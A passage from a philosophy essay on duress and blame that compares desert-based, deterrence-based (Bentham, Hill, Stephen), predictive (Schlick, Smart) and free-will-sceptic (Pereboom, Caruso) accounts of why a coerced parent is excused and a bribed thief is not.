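Compatibilists can look for a relevant difference between the cases, such as that other people deliberately use Plum for their own ends in the first but not in the last. Pereboom answers that Plum would seem no more to blame if we replaced the neuroscientists with a machine that nobody designed. This is a fair point, and it has a parallel in duress, where the driver who escapes the flood has as good an excuse as the one who obeys the gunman. But refusing would have the same terrible consequences for both drivers. Plum's cases have in common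 that factors beyond his control determine what he does, and whether that excuses anyone is the point in dispute.

Michael McKenna proposed that compatibilists resist the argument at its first case. Most of us would blame Plum in the last case, at least before thinking about determinism. If the cases do not differ in any way that matters, we could reason in the other direction and conclude that he is also to blame when the neuroscientists press the button. That conclusion is uncomfortable, though perhaps less so if the button only makes him as selfish as many ordinary murderers.

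Whichever reply is best, Plum's plea is not duress. Nobody has threatened him, and if he had let White live, he would have given up only the advantage he hoped to gain. If he has an excuse because factors beyond his control determined his choice, then under determinism the profiteer and the parent have it too. The parent also has a second excuse, the gunman's threat, which the profiteer lacks however the debate about determinism turns out.

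## Excusing without free will or desert

Someone who thinks the debate about determinism is hopeless, or that the sceptics have won it, still has to decide how to treat the two drivers. One approach is to ask what punishing or blaming them would achieve, rather than what they deserve. If punishing the profiteer does some good and punishing the parent does none, we have a reason to treat them differently, and it does not depend on free will.

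### The law's threat and the gunman's

Hobbes gave an early version of this argument. He held that no law can oblige people to abandon their own preservation, so anyone who breaks the law in terror of immediate death has a complete excuse. He added that even if such a law were binding, it would not work, because a man who will die now if he obeys and only later if he disobeys gains time by disobeying. Hobbes excused someone who steals food in a famine for the same reason, so his excuse does not require a threat from another person.

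Bentham's *Cases Unmeet for Punishment* (1789) made the idea more systematic. It starts from the premise that all punishment is an evil, which we should inflict only to prevent a greater one. Punishment is "groundless" if the act did more good than harm, which covers people who chose the lesser evil. It is "inefficacious" if it could not have prevented the act. Bentham puts duress under this heading, because the legal penalty "cannot appear greater" than what the person expects to suffer by refusing. He treats dangers from nature the same way, and has a separate paragraph for a man whose hand somebody else pushes. The parent, the driver escaping the flood and the driver whose hands a stronger person moves therefore all escape punishment, and Bentham doesn't have to ask whether their wills were free.

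However, other motives can also be stronger than the fear of prison. In a note, Bentham concedes this about religion and the love of reputation, but he refuses to excuse people who act on them, partly because courts could not establish the facts. Yet if a gang member beat a shopkeeper out of loyalty to the gang, and we somehow knew that no penalty would have stopped him, Bentham's principle would seem to excuse him.

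The million in case (c) may also outweigh the fear of prison, but the law can still deter the driver. A court can confiscate the money, so that the driver gains nothing by taking the car, but it cannot give the parent back a dead child.

### Hart and Stephen

Hart finds a gap in Bentham's argument. Even if the threat of punishment could not have influenced a particular person, punishing that person may still deter others. If the law recognised no excuses, some people who now commit crimes in the hope of faking an excuse might be deterred. This objection is awkward for Bentham because he thought setting an example was the most important purpose of punishment.

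The legal scholar Glanville Williams, whom Hart quotes, argued that scientific tests can pick out the insane, so sane criminals cannot exploit their exemption. This argument is less convincing for duress, because two friends can easily stage a threat. Hart would still keep the excuse because it protects individuals.

Stephen, a Victorian judge, wanted duress to reduce the sentence but not excuse the crime, and he thought the loss of deterrence was the decisive objection to an excuse. *James Fitzjames Stephen on duress* quotes his remark that "criminal law is itself a system of compulsion on the widest scale". He asked whether the law should withdraw its threats as soon as someone makes opposing ones. He thought the law should forbid a crime most firmly when the temptation to commit it is strongest. If a gunman says "steal the car or I shoot", promising not to punish the theft removes one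 of the few reasons the person threatened has to refuse.

### The gunman's calculation

Excusing people who yield may also encourage gunmen to threaten them. Suppose a gunman gains *G* if the driver complies, and making the threat costs him *c*, including his trouble and the prison sentence he risks. He profits on average if the driver's chance of complying is greater than *c*/*G*. If he gains $20,000 from the car and the threat costs him the equivalent of $5,000, he profits on average by threatening anyone who is more than 25 per cent likely to give in.

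Stephen opposed a defence of duress but favoured one of necessity. This can look perverse, since the person in danger may face the same choice in both cases. It makes more sense if the purpose of refusing the excuse is to discourage threats, because natural dangers such as floods can't be deterred.

However, denying the excuse discourages threats only if it makes people less likely to comply. Let *D* be what the driver expects to lose by refusing to comply, *w* the driver's reluctance to commit the crime, and *E* the expected punishment. The driver complies if *D* is greater than *w* when the law excuses the crime, or greater than *w* + *E* when the law punishes it. So the punishment changes the decision only if *D* is between *w* and *w* + *E*. For a driver with no scruples, *w* is zero, so the punishment deters the driver only if the driver fears it more than the threat.

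The table uses the earlier scale of losses (1 for a scratched car, 100 for a broken arm and 1,000 for the child's death). As before, refusing raises the risk by 75 percentage points. The driver has a 50% chance of a prison sentence, which counts as a loss of 300, so *E* is 150. The figures for reluctance are invented.

| Threat | Demand | *D* | *w* | *w* + *E* | What the prospect of punishment changes |
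|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scratched car | Take a car | 0.75 | 10 | 160 | Nothing, since the driver refuses anyway |
| A broken arm | Take a car | 75 | 10 | 160 | The driver refuses instead of yielding |
| The child's death | Take a car | 750 | 10 | 160 | Nothing, since the driver yields anyway |
| The child's death | Kill a stranger | 750 | 700 | 850 | The driver refuses instead of yielding |

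Hobbes and Bentham are right about the third row. To deter this parent, *E* would have to be at least 740. With an even chance of conviction, the sentence would have to be at least as bad as 1,480, which is worse than losing the child.

Real people differ, so a law changes how many of them give in to a threat. Suppose 95 per cent of parents would take a car to save their child if the law excused them, and 93 per cent if it punished them. Both figures are far above 25 per cent, so the gunman makes the threat under either law. If he threatens a thousand parents, punishment makes 20 more of them refuse. As a result, 20 fewer cars are taken and about 15 more children die, and the courts can convict the 930 parents who still take a car. Bentham counted the pain of the people whom a law restrains among the harms of punishment, and here that harm is very large.

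The result is different when the gunman threatens to break the driver's arm. Punishment might then reduce compliance from 60 per cent to 15 per cent, which is too low for the threat to be worth making. If gunmen know this, they will seldom make the threat, and there will be few broken arms and few trials. This is the best case for Stephen's position, and it supports refusing the excuse when the threat is moderate, much as a standard of reasonable firmness does.

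But a gunman who learns that only grave threats excuse people has a reason to make graver ones. The law can counter this by punishing him more severely. With 95 per cent of parents complying, threatening a child stops being profitable once it costs him more than $19,000, and a longer sentence can raise the cost above that without convicting any parents. A longer sentence will not deter a gunman who is sure he will escape, but punishing the parents would hardly deter him either.

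### A utilitarian theory of duress

Hill's *A Utilitarian Theory of Duress* (1999) develops Bentham's idea into a detailed account of the law. Hill calls an act "absolutely undeterrable" if the threat behind it is so serious and immediate that no realistic prospect of punishment could have prevented it. Hill argues that the law should always excuse such acts. An act is "conditionally undeterrable" if the punishment needed to prevent it would do more harm than good. In Hill's example, a street gang will assault a youth unless he helps them vandalise a school. A very harsh sentence might have deterred him, but the harm of such sentences for vandalism would outweigh the benefit, so the law should excuse him too.

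Hill thinks the purposes of punishment other than deterrence do not apply. People who commit crimes under duress are usually no more dangerous afterwards than anyone else, so there is no need to reform them or lock them up. People who recklessly exposed themselves to threats are different, because they may well do so again and the law can deter the recklessness.

Excusing people also does some good. It spares them punishment and the rest of us the fear of having to choose between our safety and our liberty. It also encourages people to give in to threats when they should. Suppose a robber will kill an acquaintance of yours unless you help him rob a bank. You might not care enough about the acquaintance to risk prison, so Hill would remove that risk by excusing you. The excuse then matters most to someone under rather little pressure. That is an odd result for a theory of duress, though Hill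 accepts that the defence overlaps with necessity here.

Hill treats intimidated witnesses more strictly. Hobbes's frightened man gains time by breaking the law, but a witness who refuses to testify may not. A judge can jail the witness immediately, while the gang's revenge may come much later, or never if the police protect the witness. Hill also worries that criminals who can silence witnesses will grow bolder, by the same calculation the gunman makes. A witness could still plead duress under Hill's theory, but the plea would seldom succeed.

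The weakest part of the theory is its claim that absolute undeterrability depends only on the threat and not on the crime. Most parents would find it far harder to kill a stranger than to take a car. As the last row of the table shows, a moderate penalty may be enough to deter a parent who is already close to refusing. Deterrence may therefore give the law a reason to refuse the excuse for murder. But a parent who doesn't mind killing strangers would yield whatever the penalty. If undeterrability excuses, this callous parent has a better excuse than one who is horrified by what the gunman demands.

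Hill avoids this result by holding both parents to the same standard, that of a person of reasonable firmness. Hill's reasons are mainly practical, such as making excuses harder to fake and verdicts more consistent. These are good reasons for a court, but our question is about blame, and they do not explain why the callous parent would still seem more to blame if we knew all the facts.

### What a coerced theft reveals

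Another way to excuse people without appealing to free will is to look at what an act shows about the person and how we might change what they do. Moritz Schlick, the founder of the Vienna Circle, argued in *Problems of Ethics* (1930) that to ask who is responsible for an act is to ask whose motives we have to influence to prevent such acts. When someone acts with a pistol at his chest, we have to influence the person holding the pistol. Schlick could therefore hold the gunman responsible and excuse the driver without deciding whether either could have done otherwise.

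J. J. C. Smart argued similarly in "Free-Will, Praise and Blame" (1961). If a schoolboy neglects his homework because he is lazy, blaming him may do some good, but if he is not clever enough to do it, blame is useless. Smart also distinguished blame from "dispraise", which grades people's characters much as we grade their looks, without implying that they had free will. In this sense we can dispraise the profiteer's greed, but we find little to dispraise in the parent's theft.

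A calculation shows why. Suppose one person in a hundred is a habitual thief. Given an easy chance to steal a car for profit, half of habitual thieves would take it, but only one in a thousand other people would. Learning that someone stole a car for profit then raises the probability that they are a habitual thief from 1 per cent to about 83 per cent. Now suppose that every habitual thief and 95 per cent of everyone else would steal a car to save their own child. Learning that someone did so leaves the probability at about 1 per cent.

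This approach can also explain why small threats do not excuse. If most people would risk a broken finger rather than send an innocent man to prison, someone who sends him there to save a finger shows that they are unusually willing to sacrifice others. Giving in to a threat of death reveals much less about a person, because so many people would do the same.

The bribe is harder to explain. If 60 per cent of honest people would take a stranger's car for a million, then someone who does so is still less than 2 per cent likely to be a habitual thief, and is unlikely to receive such an offer again. Yet almost everyone blames the driver in (c). Smart could say that greed is a fault however common it is, and that loving one's child is not. Both claims seem right, but neither comes from the statistics. We need another standard to decide which traits revealed by an act count against a person.

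### A debate on LessWrong

Goetz defends a similar view in *Separate morality from free will*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Goetz thinks that morality is about doing the right thing, and that deciding which values are right is hard enough without adding the problem of free will. On this view, we should care about people's intentions because these help us predict whether they will do the right thing in future, but we need not care whether the intentions were free in some deeper sense. We should also care whether a person was forced to act at gunpoint, because the blame then belongs to the person with the gun.

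One commenter objected that free will, in its everyday sense, means acting deliberately and without coercion, and that there are good practical reasons to forgive people who lacked it. Goetz replied that the post had already allowed for this, and that philosophers such as Kant mean something else by the term. The two hardly disagree about duress, since both excuse the parent without assuming that the universe is undetermined.

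Another commenter imagined Dr. Evil using a mind-control ray to make someone do terrible things. Once the ray is destroyed, we can learn nothing from those acts about what the person will do. The same commenter then raised a more troubling case, in which one person behaves well in one situation and badly in another, and a second person does the reverse. Which of them is better seems to depend on which situation will arise. On that view, an honest parent would become a worse person when a gunman moves into the neighbourhood.

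Goetz could reply that character consists of how people would behave across many situations, including ones they never face. This is a better measure of character, but it no longer measures how much harm we should expect from someone.

### What a free-will sceptic means by an excuse

Hart admitted that he could not answer a critic who asks what justifies punishing anyone at all, even a calculating criminal under a system with generous excuses. Free-will sceptics press this question. Gregg Caruso and Pereboom, who devised the manipulation cases about Professor Plum, reject basic desert, the idea that people deserve blame or punishment simply for having knowingly done wrong. They keep practices that have aims other than giving people what they deserve.

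In *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014), Pereboom describes a forward-looking kind of blame. We ask someone why they did what they did, and whether they think it was right. If the answer is unsatisfactory, we may protest and urge them to change. The aims are to protect potential victims, help the wrongdoer improve and repair relationships.

Caruso's *Rejecting Retributivism* (2021) takes a similar approach to crime, comparing the detention of criminals to quarantine. We may isolate someone with a dangerous infection, although they do not deserve it, because other people have a right to protect themselves. For the same reason we may detain dangerous criminals, but we must restrict them no more than safety requires, treat them decently and try to rehabilitate them. Caruso also gives priority to removing the causes of crime, such as poverty, just as public health aims to prevent disease.

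Sceptics think that even the profiteer doesn't deserve blame, so they cannot say that the gunman's threat takes away blame the parent would otherwise have deserved. For them, "excused" has to mean that, given the explanation, there is no reason to protest or to try to reform the person. The owner has no reason to ask the parent who says "He was going to kill my son" to become a different sort of person, but has every reason to ask this of the profiteer who says "I wanted the money". In ordinary cases, then, sceptics excuse the same people that everyone else does.

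In *Is Morality Open to the Free Will Skeptic?*, Morris examines Pereboom's defence of morality in *Living Without Free Will* and concludes that free will sceptics should stop making moral claims about people and their actions, because they cause confusion by giving moral terms new meanings. This matters for duress because an excuse presupposes that the act was wrong. If nobody could have acted otherwise, it is unclear in what sense the profiteer ought to have left the car alone.

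Pereboom later answered that "ought" can express a recommendation about what would be best, which can still influence what people do next. He can also call an act bad without saying that the person who did it deserves to suffer. These claims are weaker than the ones most people make when they accuse someone of stealing, but they are enough to distinguish the two drivers.

### The locksmith whom the gang will visit again

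A gang threatens to kill a locksmith's son unless the locksmith opens a stranger's house. He opens it. The police cannot find the gang, and everyone expects it to return next month.

If we judge the locksmith by the harm we should expect from him, he looks worse than many burglars. Hill's usual claim that people who yielded to threats are no more dangerous than anyone else does not apply to the locksmith. Punishing him would still not deter him, but locking him up would keep him from opening more houses.

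The obvious reply is that guarding the locksmith's son would be better and cheaper. Schlick would add that we ought to influence the gang, not the locksmith. But if nobody can protect the boy, and next month the gang wants access to a laboratory that stores a lethal virus, Caruso's approach might allow the authorities to confine the locksmith for a time, in comfort and with his family. That seems acceptable, and people who believe in desert could agree, since they also accept quarantine for the blameless.

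Those who believe in desert would still insist that the burglar has done something to deserve confinement and the locksmith has not. A sceptic can't say this, but can point to another real difference, which is that the burglar's values need to change and the locksmith's do not. Someone who looks only at expected harm can't give that reply.

### The thief who will never steal again

Suppose the profiteer sells the car and then has a stroke that leaves him unable to commit another crime. He and the parent are now equally harmless, so a theory based only on future danger implies that we should treat them alike. A commenter on Goetz's post raised the same problem by comparing a soldier whose violence comes from post-traumatic stress with a sadistic killer. The commenter observed that very few people would give them the same sentence, even if they were equally likely to reoffend.

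Deterrence theorists can still punish the thief as an example to others, but they have a reason to do so only if others will hear of it. If the public would believe a false report that he was in prison, the report would deter other thieves just as well and spare him the suffering, though the car's owner might reasonably feel cheated.

Pereboom's approach does better, because protection is only one of its aims. The thief still owes the owner the money and an apology, and if he feels no remorse, there is reason to protest even though he is harmless. The parent may owe compensation too, but has no greed to renounce. This distinction depends on what each of them cared about, an idea taken from theories about quality of will. Sceptics can use that idea consistently, since they accept that some people disregard others and deny only that this makes them deserve to suffer.

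If the thief has already repaid the owner, apologised and sincerely changed, there is nothing left for the sceptic to do. Some people would say he still deserves a penalty. Others would forgive him, but would still think he had done something that needed forgiveness.

### The innocent person whose punishment would deter

Suppose gangs are forcing parents all over a city to steal cars. The authorities could stop this by sending one innocent woman to prison for life and falsely announcing that she had yielded to a threat. Other parents would be so frightened of prison that the gangs' threats would no longer work.

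A theory based only on deterrence seems to recommend this if the numbers are large enough. Hill answers the general form of the objection by doubting that utilitarian and retributive theories systematically disagree about duress. Hill also argues that retributivists have not defined blameworthiness clearly enough to compare the results, and prefers rules to case-by-case calculation, partly because everyone suffers under a system that might punish them for things they did not control.

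These are good reasons not to let officials frame people, since such schemes usually come out, but they don't explain what is wrong with a scheme that stays secret. The problem also arises without deception. A law against yielding to a threatened broken arm might stop most such threats by imprisoning the few people who still gave in. Hart would say that this sacrifices those people's protection for the safety of others, which even someone who thinks the sacrifice worthwhile should admit.

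Theories based on prediction give no reason to imprison the woman, because she has done nothing to suggest she is dangerous. They have more trouble with someone who has never committed a crime but whom a reliable test identifies as a future thief. Sceptics face this problem too, since people can be quarantined before they infect anyone. Caruso can reply that our predictions are poor and that liberty matters a great deal, but the first part of this reply would weaken if predictions improved.

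Pereboom and Caruso both reject using people merely as a means to deter others, so neither would imprison the woman. They cannot explain this by saying that she, unlike a real thief, does not deserve prison. But rights need not depend on desert. Taking a patient's spare kidney from her is wrong whether or not she deserves to keep it, and the woman can have the same kind of claim to her liberty. The real thief has that claim too, so a consistent sceptic must also refuse to give him a savage sentence as a warning to others. Many people who believe in desert would agree, because they think such a sentence is more than he deserves.

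### Resentment and relief

The car's owner was angry before anyone mentioned deterrence or rehabilitation. When the owner learns about the gunman, the anger fades because the theft carried no insult, rather than because the parent is undeterrable or unlikely to steal again. Theories of deterrence and prediction leave out this exchange between owner and parent. On these theories, a car thief is something like a faulty lock, which we repair or replace without resentment.

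Pereboom keeps more of ordinary blame. The owner can still confront the thief, demand an explanation and be sad about what happened. But the owner must give up the thought that it would be good in itself for the thief to suffer, and the anger that depends on it. This may be a gain, especially for people who have been angry for years. But a victim who believes that a crime against them calls for punishment will not feel that sorrow and protest are an equivalent response.

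Scepticism also changes what we can say to the parent. It is little comfort to someone who took a stranger's car to save a child to hear that nobody ever deserves blame, because that is equally true of the man who stole one for money. The parent wants to hear that the two thefts were different. A sceptic can truthfully say so, but only by talking about the gunman, the child and the consequences of refusing.
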